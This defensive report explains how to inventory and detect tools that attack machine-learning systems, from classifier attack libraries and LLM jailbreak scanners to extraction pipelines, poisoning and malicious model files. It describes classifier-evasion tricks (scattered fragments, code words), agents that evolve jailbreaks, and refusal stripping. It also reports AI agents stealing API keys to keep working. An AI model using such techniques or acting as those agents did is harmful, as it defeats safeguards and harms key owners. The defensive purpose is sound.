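# Detecting and neutralising the tools used to attack machine-learning systems

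## What attack tools are, and how detecting them differs from screening inputs

An attack tool is software that an adversary uses to prepare, run or scale an attack on a machine-learning system. Some attack tools compute misleading images, some send thousands of test prompts to a chatbot, and some only open fake accounts and keep them active. Defenders can respond in two broad ways, by screening inputs or by detecting tools. Input screening means judging each request, or each exchange with a model, by its own content. Tool detection means inferring from traces that a particular program, or kind of program, is behind some activity. A trace is anything observable that the software leaves, such as request headers, the timing of requests, a recurring phrase, unusual pixel statistics in an image, or the contents of a file. Spam filters have long combined the two approaches, and companies that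 sell access to large AI models now do the same.

### Models, queries and the four main attacks

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers (billions of them in a large language model), until the outputs fit the examples. The developer then deploys the model on new inputs, such as photographs to label, emails to sort or questions to answer. Most users of large commercial models never have a copy of the parameters. They send an input to a server and receive an output, through a web page or through an application programming interface (API), a channel meant for other software. Each request is called a query. Many attack tools depend on the fact that anyone who can write a short script can send thousands of queries.

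*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker controls. An attacker may control the training data or the model itself, or may only be able to send queries. Four kinds of attack matter most for a study of tools.

In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an input so that a deployed model produces the wrong output, often through changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers have used such attacks to make image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. For language models, the nearest equivalent is the jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round the developer's restrictions on the model's answers. Vassilev and colleagues classify jailbreaks separately, as direct prompting attacks, but these also target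 a trained model through its inputs. People write some jailbreaks by hand, for instance by asking the model to play a character, and generate others with software. One type of program searches for strings of text that make a compliant answer more likely. Another pairs an attacker model, which writes candidate prompts, with a judge model, which scores the target's replies, and can run without human involvement.

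Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by querying it and training another model on the answers. The technique, called distillation, is lawful in itself and routine. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Distillation becomes extraction when someone uses it on another company's model without permission. NIST's definition is wider and includes attempts to recover a model's architecture and parameters. According to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, exact recovery is impossible, so an attacker usually aims for a copy that performs about as well.

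Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or changes training examples so that the finished model misbehaves. If the model misbehaves only when a particular word or pattern appears in the input, the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues record several attempts around 2016 to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier by sending it millions of emails, which would have required automated tools.

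Attackers use malicious model files to target people who build on models that somebody else trained. A downloaded model may carry a backdoor in its parameters, and researchers have found backdoors that survive further training by the new owner. Some file formats also allow an attacker's code to run when a program opens the file. The 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy had a separate entry for this, "deserialization vulnerability", named after the step in which a program rebuilds a stored object from disk.

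### What counts as an attack tool

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. One of its entries, *Obtain Capabilities*, divides the software that adversaries acquire into programs specific to attacks on AI and generic programs that they repurpose. *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations* covers the first group and names CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox, three libraries that researchers published so that others could reproduce their work. *Software Tools* covers the second group and notes that software used against AI systems need not involve AI. For example, a program that registers email addresses in bulk becomes an attack tool when someone uses it to run an extraction campaign.

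The definition therefore depends on how a program is used, and the same program can be an attack tool in one case and not in another. Developers run garak and PyRIT, two open-source scanners, to find weaknesses in their own models before anyone else does. In March 2023 Microsoft and MITRE released Arsenal, a plug-in that MITRE (2023) presented as an automated attack library for security staff without a deep background in machine learning. Such a library also makes attacks easy for inexperienced attackers. A defender who finds traces of one of these programs in a log still doesn't know whether the traffic came from an intruder, a customer testing a product built on the model, or a colleague.

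The definition excludes AI that people use to attack anything other than machine-learning systems. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Russian, North Korean, and Chinese Hackers Misusing ChatGPT for Cyberattacks* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop a remote access trojan, a program that gives an intruder control of someone else's computer. The trojan is ordinary malware rather than an attack tool in the sense used here, because its victims would have been computer owners. The distinction is less clear when a criminal has to defeat a model's safeguards to get the malware written. Software that generated the jailbreak would count as an attack tool because its target was the model, whatever the criminal did with the answer.

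### Input screening today

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a screening system for one narrow danger, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier model to score the user's prompt for harmfulness and another to score the model's answer. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original system cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing compute use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

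Testers later found attacks that exploited the gap between the two classifiers. Some scattered harmless-looking fragments of a forbidden question through a long piece of code for the model to reassemble. Others defined code words in the prompt, so that an answer about chemical reagents seemed to be about food flavourings when scored without the prompt. Anthropic then built an exchange classifier, which scored the answer together with its prompt. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run.

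Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation needed by using a cascade. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes. The probe is little more than a weighted sum of values the model already computes internally, so it adds almost no computation. When its score passes a threshold, a stronger classifier, fine-tuned from a small Claude model, also scores the exchange, and the system decides on a weighted combination of the two scores. The team ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

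Anthropic describes the 0.05% flag rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. This comparison somewhat favours the new system, because when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own tests, their version flagged only 0.073% of production traffic. The 0.05% also includes harmful queries that were correctly flagged, so it is not quite a false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that a detector wrongly flags.

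The evidence on robustness comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to break the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. A vulnerability counts as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The older design had yielded 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, a rate that would produce three or four in 198,000. The new system is therefore probably better, but counts this small are weak evidence of how much better.

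### The two approaches side by side

This system checks both sides of the conversation, but only one exchange at a time. Vassilev and colleagues list logging user activity and banning malicious users as a separate measure from this kind of defence.

| | Input screening | Tool detection |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | One request or one exchange | A program, with the accounts, sessions or files it touches |
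| Evidence | What the content means or asks for | Traces such as headers, timing, repeated wording and file contents |
| Time needed | The length of the exchange | Anything from one request to weeks of traffic |
| Actions available | Refuse, or cut an answer short | Ban or limit accounts, warn other companies, pursue the operator |
| Typical miss | Harm spread over requests that each look fine | Attacks that involve no software, or too little activity to show a pattern |

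What an attacker gives up to evade detection depends on the evidence the defender uses. To get past a content classifier, the attacker must disguise the content, which tends to make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such disguises on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. To hide a tool, the attacker has to vary the wording, slow down, or buy more accounts, none of which makes the answers worse. Anthropic describes a proxy network, a reselling service that forwards many users' requests to a model through accounts the operator controls. The network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction traffic with the requests of unrelated customers. An adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and changes the tool in response, can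 keep doing this until the money runs out.

Detection speed matters because an attacker keeps whatever a tool collects before it is caught. A content classifier can stop an answer halfway through a sentence. Tool detection can be just as quick when a scanner's name appears in a request header, because a signature (a fixed rule that matches a known tool's trace) will catch it on the first request. When the evidence is a pattern across requests, detection has to wait for the pattern to build up. Anthropic says it detected an extraction campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax while the campaign was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic considers this unusually early, but the campaign still amounted to more than 13 million exchanges.

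If a classifier wrongly refuses a request, the user loses one answer and can rephrase the question. A mistaken ban takes away the whole service, perhaps from a business that depends on it, so a ban requires stronger evidence than a single odd request. An accumulated pattern of requests can provide that evidence. Usage caps and charges for blocked queries fall between refusals and bans, and The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists both alongside outright bans.

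That article also shows that screening and tool detection can both apply to the same type of attack, so the table should not be read as assigning each type to one method. Anthropic now runs a two-stage classifier on requests to catch attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers. Extraction is usually the standard case for tool detection, because the individual requests look so ordinary. But a request for hidden reasoning can be recognisable on its own, and screening can then block it immediately.

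Each approach also misses some attacks that more computing power would not help it catch. The Hacker News reports that the Russian-speaking operator, whose direct requests for malicious code were refused, asked for building blocks instead and assembled them elsewhere. None of the pieces was malicious in itself, and a classifier that refused them all would also have refused many ordinary programmers. For the other approach, Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign actors have bought logs of conversations that other people held with American models through legitimate accounts. The buyer does not need to send the developer any queries, and the traffic that produced the logs may be legitimate.

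### A thousand accounts and one prompt

Suppose that a thousand accounts each send a model 20 requests a day. Each request asks for a careful, step-by-step analysis of a different small table of sales figures, and none breaks a rule. A content classifier that wrongly flagged 0.05% of requests would stop about ten of the day's 20,000, each from a different account, and an engineer who reviewed them would correctly conclude that they were errors. Twenty requests a day is also far too few to exceed a per-account limit.

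Now suppose the engineer compares the accounts. Without the tables, every request is the same sixty words, give or take a synonym. Each account sends its requests at regular intervals through the night. On Tuesday all thousand accounts stop for the same eleven minutes and then resume together, as they would if one machine had restarted. One program sent all 20,000 acceptable requests, and in a month it will have gathered 600,000 worked answers, enough for a sizeable training set.

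The engineer can infer from the log only that one program is responsible. A thousand shopkeepers who had installed the same bookkeeping add-on might produce much the same log, including the restart, if the add-on ran its analyses overnight from a central server. To tell an attack tool from such an add-on, the engineer needs other facts, such as who pays for the accounts and whether the program has a publisher who will answer an email.

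Anthropic has published a similar prompt from its own investigations, an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights backed by complete reasoning. Any office worker might write such a prompt, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. In the related case of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, Anthropic also found shared payment methods and synchronised timing. The bookkeeping add-on would lack this kind of corroboration.

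In the opposite case, a person with a three-year-old account uses an ordinary browser to ask a single question about making a nerve agent, placed inside a short story. The client fingerprint, meaning the device, browser and connection properties by which a defender recognises the software that sends a request, matches that of millions of other people. The request follows no template, and there is no second request to compare it with. Tool detection cannot catch this attack because no tool is involved. The only evidence is the meaning of the text, which a content classifier can act on before the model has finished its first paragraph.

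A common case between these extremes is a prompt that someone found through a long search. Effective jailbreaks are hard to find. Testers in the Constitutional Classifiers++ trial averaged nearly two attempts a minute. Cunningham and colleagues report that, against an earlier version of the cascade, expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks (ones that work across most questions in a domain) only with substantial effort and automated tools. A search like that leaves a long run of similar queries, which stateful detection is designed to find by storing earlier queries and judging new ones against them. Once the search succeeds, the finder can post the resulting text on a forum, and the next user need only paste it once.

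### Why a defender needs both

The large developers already combine the two. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes combining classifiers and API-level protections with investigations into coordinated extraction attempts. The company says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, according to *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), from the Spanish news site OKDIARIO. In *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in October 2026, Anthropic claims that the amount of data harvested by extraction campaigns fell by 90% to 99%. By then, Anthropic had introduced its request classifier, with a stated false positive rate below 0.1%, and banned tens of thousands of accounts.

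Those figures do not show how much each layer contributes. Anthropic's reduction reflects the combined effect of the classifier, the bans and new controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, and a company can count only the extraction it recognises. The case for using both content classifiers and tool detection rests more on how attackers behave when they face only one of them. If there is only a classifier, attackers can fail as often as they like, and a rate of one serious hole in 198,000 attempts would do little to stop a script that runs all night from fresh accounts. Tool detection alone lets an attacker get a first harmful answer before there is any pattern to find, and for a question about nerve agents one answer may be enough. When both are in place, every refusal pushes the attacker to try again, and the extra attempts reveal the attack tool.

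## Listing the tools that a given system faces

To recognise attack tools, a defender first needs a list of the ones that could reach the system. The list records what each tool automates, what access it needs and where its activity would show. The access requirement usually rules out the most tools. Some need white-box access, meaning a copy of the model's parameters, and cannot run against a model kept on its developer's server. Others need only black-box access, meaning they can send queries and read the answers. A tool that opens accounts in bulk needs a sign-up page, so it does not work against a service without one.

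A tool's traces may appear in the model's request log, in sign-up and payment records, or at the point where training data and downloaded models enter the organisation. Some tools leave traces only on outside websites that host code and models, and some leave none that the defender could find. The inventory should also record whether anyone has used each tool in a real attack, because much of the literature describes attacks that researchers carried out.

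### How MITRE ATLAS records attack tools

ATLAS groups techniques by the goal they serve and links each step of its case studies to a technique. Obtaining attack software belongs to a goal called Resource Development, along with opening accounts and acquiring infrastructure. Published attack code has its own entry, *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations* (AML.T0016.000). In its July data release, MITRE ATLAS (2026) rates this technique "Realized", the highest of three maturity levels. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), "Realized" means that attackers have used a technique against AI systems in the real world, while the lowest level, "Feasible", means that it has worked in a research or academic setting.

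By May 2026 MITRE had linked three cases to the entry, and none shows criminals running CleverHans or Foolbox, two of the libraries that the entry names. In the first, somebody used metame, a program that rewrites the code of executable files, to turn a ransomware sample into many variants, and uploaded them to a virus-sharing platform. Several antivirus vendors began to classify the files as that ransomware, although most of the files would not run. In the second, two people in China used software that animates still photographs to get past a tax office's face recognition, and collected $77 million through false invoices. The third was an exercise in which a security researcher showed that EasyEdit, a program for changing the facts stored in a language model, could plant false ones. The "Realized" rating therefore rests on the first two cases. MITRE gives attackers who write their own attack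 code a separate entry, AML.T0017.000, and rates it one level lower, "Demonstrated".

ATLAS labels each case as an incident or an exercise, and the label is worth checking. Of the 26 newest cases in the July release, 19 are exercises. In at least two of the seven incidents, intruders used an AI service to control ordinary malware (SesameOp and LAMEHUG), so the model was not the target. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argued that academics had carried out some of the supposedly real-world attacks among earlier cases without malice, and that it was unclear who else would want to.

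ATLAS gives defenders little help with traces. As of May 2026, MITRE had linked no defences to AML.T0016.000. D3FEND, its companion catalogue of defensive measures, lists no artifacts (observable things such as files and logs) for the technique, and D3FEND's *Adversarial AI Attacks* lists none for attack code that adversaries write themselves. This is partly because attackers download libraries on their own computers. Defenders have to work out the traces separately. They should also recheck the list often, because ATLAS now has monthly releases, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE centre that works on the catalogue with member companies.

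### Attack libraries for classifiers

CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox collect published attacks, mainly on image classifiers, so that a user can try many of them on one model with little extra programming. TextAttack does the same for text classifiers. Some of its attacks replace words with near-synonyms until the label changes. Many of the image attacks compute a gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. They then shift the pixels to increase the error. Computing the gradient requires white-box access, either to the target or to a model that resembles it.

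An attacker who cannot get the target's parameters can train a substitute model. In one exercise in MITRE ATLAS, researchers ran clean and malicious files through a Kaspersky antivirus product and trained their own model on its verdicts. They used that model's gradients to alter malware, and most of the altered files evaded the real detector. Kaspersky could in principle have observed the first batch of files and the final test, but not the computation in between. The libraries also contain attacks that need no substitute and use only the target's answers, sometimes only the top label. To make up for the missing information, these attacks send large numbers of nearly identical queries, all of which appear in the log.

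Evidence that real attackers use these libraries is scarce. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), a group of academic and industry researchers, concluded that attackers rely on simple tactics. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that no attacker had been identified who computed gradients to craft a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders lack such a system's parameters and a convenient way to query it, and network traffic must obey technical constraints that pixels do not. But the 2026 paper cites Apruzzese's group for the absence of real cases, so it adds little independent evidence. Investigators would also be unlikely to find gradients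 that an attacker computed on their own computer.

Phishing pages show attackers' methods more directly, because the attacker has to publish the result. In another ATLAS case, phishing sites evaded a model that looked for imitations of company logos, though other parts of the detection system still caught them. The most common changes were to the style of the company name (25 instances), blurring (23) and cropping (20), all simple edits made by hand. Fuzzing automates the editing without using gradients. A program makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) treats this as a plausible method for a real adversary. An inventory for a classifier should therefore include ordinary image editors and random mutation programs as well as the academic libraries.

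### Scanners and red-teaming frameworks for language models

A scanner sends a prepared set of attack prompts to a language model and checks the replies for signs of failure. The paper *garak* (2024) compares its scanner to Nmap, a program that finds machines and services on a network by sending packets and analysing the responses. In garak, "probes" supply the prompts and "detectors" check the replies, while a harness selects the probes and matches them with detectors. The target can be any dialogue system, even one without a language model. Microsoft's PyRIT is a more flexible framework that testers can use to explore new risks and find new jailbreaks, as well as to run fixed benchmarks. Promptfoo, another open-source program, generates and runs tests against applications built on a model.

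All three need only an account, a key or an open chat window, so their activity shows in the request log. Language models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, so a prompt that is refused once may succeed on another try. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, lists this among the reasons for automated testing, which can estimate how often a failure occurs. Defenders can look for repeated attempts, because few ordinary users send the same strange prompt thirty times.

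Almost all documented use of these programs is lawful. *PyRIT* (2024) reports that Microsoft's red team had used the framework in more than 100 operations, including tests of its Copilot assistants. None of the three cases that MITRE links to AML.T0016.000 involves a scanner. This is weak evidence that attackers don't use scanners, since an intruder who runs a free one for an afternoon may never appear in a case study. Still, it suggests that a defender who sees garak in a log should first check the company's own testing schedule and ask its customers' security teams.

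### Access tools and extraction pipelines

There is much stronger evidence that criminals use software that obtains and shares access to models. None of this software requires knowledge of how the model works. A key checker tests which stolen or leaked API keys still work, and often records the account balance and the models each key gives access to. An account farm registers accounts in bulk and keeps them active, and it may include a manager such as Kiro-account-manager for handling many logins to one service. A reverse proxy forwards requests in a reselling network like the one Anthropic described, and can use stolen keys as well as fraudulent accounts.

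MITRE ATLAS describes a case in which attackers used two such tools together. They broke into cloud systems through a flaw in an old version of Laravel, a web framework, and found unprotected credentials there. A program called keychecker showed which AI services the stolen credentials could use. The attackers then set up OAI Reverse Proxy in front of the victims' accounts so that they could sell access to other criminals. The victims would get the bill, potentially thousands of dollars a day. Before using the models, the attackers also checked whether the cloud accounts were logging prompts. That check leaves a trace, and an application that only sends prompts would rarely need to make it.

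ATLAS files keychecker and the proxy under *Software Tools*, AML.T0016.001, so a defender who checked only AML.T0016.000 would miss them. Access tools and jailbreak tools can come from the same supplier. In another incident, reported by Microsoft, a group it calls Storm-2139 collected exposed customer credentials and wrote its own software, including de3u, to reach image generators and get past their safeguards. Some members built the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and the group's customers used them to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

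An extraction pipeline depends on this kind of access. It generates large numbers of prompts, spreads them across many accounts, and turns the answers into training examples for another model. ATLAS includes the campaigns that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which together used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries. That averages fewer than 700 queries per account, which a busy programmer could exceed in a few weeks. Both the request log and the account records contain traces of the pipeline, and the defender needs to combine them. The case is based on Anthropic's own report, so outsiders cannot easily check the attribution.

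### Tools that work on training data and model files

An attacker using a poison generator needs a way to get data into the training set, but doesn't need access to the finished model or, sometimes, to the company. Researchers once bought expired web domains that a large public dataset still linked to, which would have let them replace the images or text at those addresses. They found that poisoning 0.01% of the data could be enough for an attack to work.

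The metame case is a rare real incident in which the poisoning software is known. McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual number of reports about one ransomware family. The samples had arrived within a short time, their code was 74% to 98% similar, and all had the same compile time, which records when a file was built. A vendor could have seen all of this before training on the files. Nightshade also belongs to this class, although artists use it protectively, to make their pictures harmful to image generators that train on them.

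Victims download malicious model files themselves, so the attacker needs only an account on a site that hosts models. ATLAS records two such files that the security company ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Each was designed to connect to a fixed internet address and give the attacker control of the computer that opened it. Hugging Face's scanner had missed both. In a newer exercise, researchers left the parameters alone and altered the chat template, which is text packaged with the model that formats a user's message before the model processes it. The attack worked on 18 models, and a company that checks only the parameters would miss it.

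Refusal-stripping programs remove a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. They need the model's parameters, so they work only on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for download. Someone who strips a model, or downloads one already stripped, can run it on a private computer, where neither the original developer nor any other company sees the requests. MITRE rates attackers' use of generative AI, which includes these "uncensored" models, as "Realized", and notes that some sellers advertise models expressly for malicious use. A company that runs a hosted model should still list these programs, because attackers can use an uncensored model to write jailbreak prompts against its service.

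### When an AI agent writes the attack code

An AI agent, meaning a language model that can write and run code over many steps, can revise an attack program for each target. Someone who lists named programs is assuming that attackers will run them more or less as published. Three projects from 2026 show how agents make these revisions, though all three come from research or defensive testing.

*AutoRISE* (2026) gives a coding agent a single-file program that generates jailbreaks. A separate test system runs the program against several target models, and three judge models assess the answers. The agent sees which techniques worked on which targets and the judges' reasons for their scores. It then rewrites part of the program and keeps the edit only if the score improves. Google's AlphaEvolve similarly prompts language models to modify the best programs found so far. *Building Production-Ready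 Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve both to find stronger adversarial prompts for red-teaming and to design better probes for detecting misuse.

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote algorithms rather than prompts. The algorithms search for text that makes a target model give a chosen response. The agents received code for more than 30 published methods and tried to improve on them without human help. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best algorithm got 80% of 40 test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past it, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. Another algorithm, which an agent had developed entirely on unrelated models, succeeded in all 50 tests against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist instructions hidden in other text. Running this algorithm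 required the target's parameters, so the result does not carry over directly to a model behind an API.

This matters to defenders mainly because a signature written for one program may not match the next. Two runs against the OpenAI model, with the same agent and starting materials, produced quite different algorithms. But the agents invented little, and most of their gains came from recombining and tuning parts of published methods. The two best agents, built on different companies' models, converged on the same idea. The agents did much worse without the collection of existing methods. When Claude Opus 4.6 began with only one method, its best loss (a measure of how far the target still is from giving the chosen response) rose from 0.12 to 2.12, even with internet access. The published libraries therefore stay on the inventory even if no attacker runs them unmodified, because agents build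 new attacks from them.

The kind of access still determines where an agent's work is visible. An agent that experiments on a downloaded model leaves no record in anyone else's logs. If it tests each revision on a hosted model, as a system like AutoRISE could, the host's log should show batches of prompts separated by pauses, with each batch using more of the techniques that worked in the previous one. Agents remain less reliable against published defences for image classifiers. *Claudini* cites an earlier benchmark in which the best agents broke 21% of real defences and 75% of simplified ones written as exercises. That benchmark predates the newest models, so 21% is better treated as a lower bound than as a current estimate.

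### Two worked inventories

Suppose a company offers a language model through a website and an API. Anyone with an email address and a payment card can open an account, and the model's parameters stay on the company's servers.

| Tool | Visible trace | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner or red-teaming framework | Many unrelated attack prompts in quick succession, often repeated | A customer's authorised test can look the same as an intruder's |
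| Agent that rewrites its own jailbreak program | Batches of prompts whose techniques change after each round of answers | No fixed program to recognise, and any rehearsal on a downloaded model is invisible |
| Search program run on an open-weight model | One finished prompt, perhaps with a meaningless string attached | The whole search happens elsewhere |
| Key checker | One source trying many keys, with account lookups and calls that return no useful answer | A customer whose key is stolen sees only the calls on that key |
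| Account farm | Sign-ups with shared payment methods, devices or timing | Accounts bought from real people |
| Reverse proxy | One account active at all hours, with unrelated subjects and writing styles | The users behind the proxy, whose own addresses never reach the company |
| Extraction pipeline | The same prompt template across many accounts | Answers bought from legitimate customers |
| Refusal-stripping program | None on the company's systems | Everything, unless the company also publishes model parameters |

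The second system is a factory's image classifier, which sorts photographs of parts into sound and defective. Engineers adapted it from a downloaded model and retrain it each month on new photographs from suppliers. Staff reach it through an internal web service. The list for this system omits account farms and resale proxies, because the service has no public sign-up and outsiders have little reason to buy access. The likely adversary is a supplier who wants defective parts to pass, or an intruder already on the network.

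| Tool | Visible trace | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Attack library with a stolen copy of the model | Unusual access to the model file, then a few test images | The computation on the attacker's own machine |
| Attack library or mutation program that works from answers | A long series of almost identical images from one login | Tests on a substitute model, or a series spread over several logins |
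| Image editor | Blurring, cropping or other changes that differ from the supplier's earlier photographs | Edits that resemble ordinary bad photography |
| Virtual camera that feeds in prepared pictures | An unfamiliar device or camera program on the sending phone | Uploads that carry no information about the device |
| Poison generator | A burst of very similar training images, or labels that disagree with inspection results | A few altered images a month, mixed with genuine ones |
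| Malicious model file | Executable content in the download, or an unexpected outgoing connection when it opens | Backdoors in the parameters, which contain no separate program |

The first row of this table is based on an exercise described in MITRE ATLAS. A red team entered a company's network with a valid account, found the model file and its training data, and copied both. It prepared its misleading inputs offline and returned only to check them against the live system and then use them. The classifier's log would have contained only those last two steps, perhaps a handful of queries. The earlier steps left traces in the login records and file servers, which in many companies belong to a different team from the one that runs the model. The inventory should therefore list who holds each log and what it would show.

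## Recognising known tools by the traces their software leaves

Many of the programs on such an inventory are free to download, so a defender can run a copy and study what it sends. Other people who run the same program with its default settings will send much the same things, and a signature relies on this repetition. Writing a signature takes six steps.

### From a copy of the tool to a rule

The defender starts by collecting request metadata, because a rule can only match what the server records. The log should hold each request's time, source address, account or key, headers and the way the client opened the connection. The company that hosts a model often lacks some of this, because when people use the model through an application, every request comes from the application's server. Microsoft lets developers attach the end user's address or identity to each call to a model on its Azure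 cloud, so that a security alert can identify one user and the developer can block only that user.

Next, the defender runs the tool in a test environment against a server they control, and repeats the run with a different account, computer and version each time. The third step is to record what stays constant. A scanner, for example, might change its session numbers and the order of its prompts with every run, but always send the same nine headers in the same order and make the same spelling mistake in one of its test prompts.

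The defender then writes a rule and tests it on ordinary traffic, recording matches without blocking anything. A rule based on the nine headers alone might match 3,000 accounts in a month of old logs, because the scanner's author used a popular programming library that sends those headers for everyone who uses it. If the rule also requires the misspelt prompt from the same account, perhaps four accounts remain, few enough for an engineer to check each one.

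The last step is to retire the rule. The scanner's developer may correct the spelling in the next release, and the rule will then match only people with old copies. Or a blogger may quote the prompt, and the rule will match curious readers who paste it into a chatbot. The defender therefore checks the rules against each new release of the tool and deletes those that no longer match it or that have begun to match customers.

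### Decoy servers as sensors

A defender who has no copy of a tool can set up a honeypot and wait for someone to use the tool against it. A honeypot is a decoy server that imitates a real service and records what its visitors do. It has no customers, so almost every request comes from someone who is exploring.

Decoys that imitate model servers attract many visitors because many real model servers are open to the internet. Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, has no built-in authentication, and owners often mistakenly configure it to accept connections from anywhere. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found nearly 20,000 exposed servers, according to *OllamaDrama* (2026), which introduces an Ollama decoy named Ollure. The paper also cites a study that observed 152,137 Ollama endpoints over 362 days. The second figure is cumulative, so the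 number open on any one day was probably much lower.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs tens of thousands of decoys in a network called MadPot. It automatically turns new techniques recorded by the decoys into signatures and passes these to detection services such as GuardDuty, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026). Attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. The median time before anyone contacted a new sensor fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes the same 107 minutes as the time to the first attack, which is a stronger claim because a first contact may only be a check that the server exists.

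Decoys can also contain false credentials called canary tokens, which raise an alert when somebody tries to use them. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a fleet of decoys with AWS canary tokens in their files. Over six days, one operator working from Google Cloud machines stole 53 of these tokens. Within ten seconds of each theft, the operator tried to use the credentials to run the cheapest model in Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to models. On 3 September the attempt came from a machine that had never touched the decoys, so a list of the decoys' visitors would not have included its address. Canary tokens produce very few false alarms, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use one.

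A decoy sometimes records much more than is needed to write a signature. Cybernews' *AI credential theft campaign used stolen API keys to scale* reports that AI agents running on Artex, an open-source program for testing security, spent about a month in October and November 2026 stealing model keys from exposed applications. The agents used the stolen keys to keep working. Some of their requests went to Amazon's MadPot decoys, which imitated services for reaching language models. An agent typically sends its notes with each request, because the model needs them to choose the next step, so Amazon received a record of the campaigns that named hundreds of targets. Amazon warned that the agents had not necessarily broken into all of them.

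### Client names and connection fingerprints

The easiest trace to check is the user agent, a line of text in which client software gives its name and version. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* documents an alert for requests to Azure AI resources whose user agent Microsoft's threat intelligence has linked to suspected malicious intent. The description adds that the customer's resources "were likely compromised". The user agent is weak evidence for that conclusion because anyone can edit it, and Microsoft rates the alert as medium severity.

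A second Microsoft alert detects changes in how clients reach a resource, such as a new user agent, address range or method of authentication, and doesn't depend on a list of bad names. It can expose a thief who uses a stolen key with different software. It can also raise a false alarm when the customer's engineers switch to a new library, and Microsoft acknowledges that valid requests may trigger it.

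The operator whom hrbrmstr followed shows that a declared name is of little use against someone who expects defenders to check it. Each run used between 43 and 473 forged user agents, including those of old browsers and of AI companies' crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Blocking any one name would have missed most of the requests, and defenders couldn't have blocked every name without shutting out the real crawlers. But switching between names left a trace of its own, because a genuine crawler doesn't return a moment later under a competitor's name. Regardless of user agent, the operator also began each run by requesting a file path that contained the same unusual phrase, then tried a list of places where developers keep credentials.

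Connection fingerprints take more effort to alter because they come from the networking software that a tool uses. To open an encrypted connection, a client first sends an unencrypted greeting, the Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports. Different networking software sends different lists. The JA3 and JA4 methods condense the greeting into a short code that a server can compare with codes from earlier connections, without decrypting anything. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) argues that such fingerprints are difficult to manipulate and that defenders can use them to decide which connections to investigate first.

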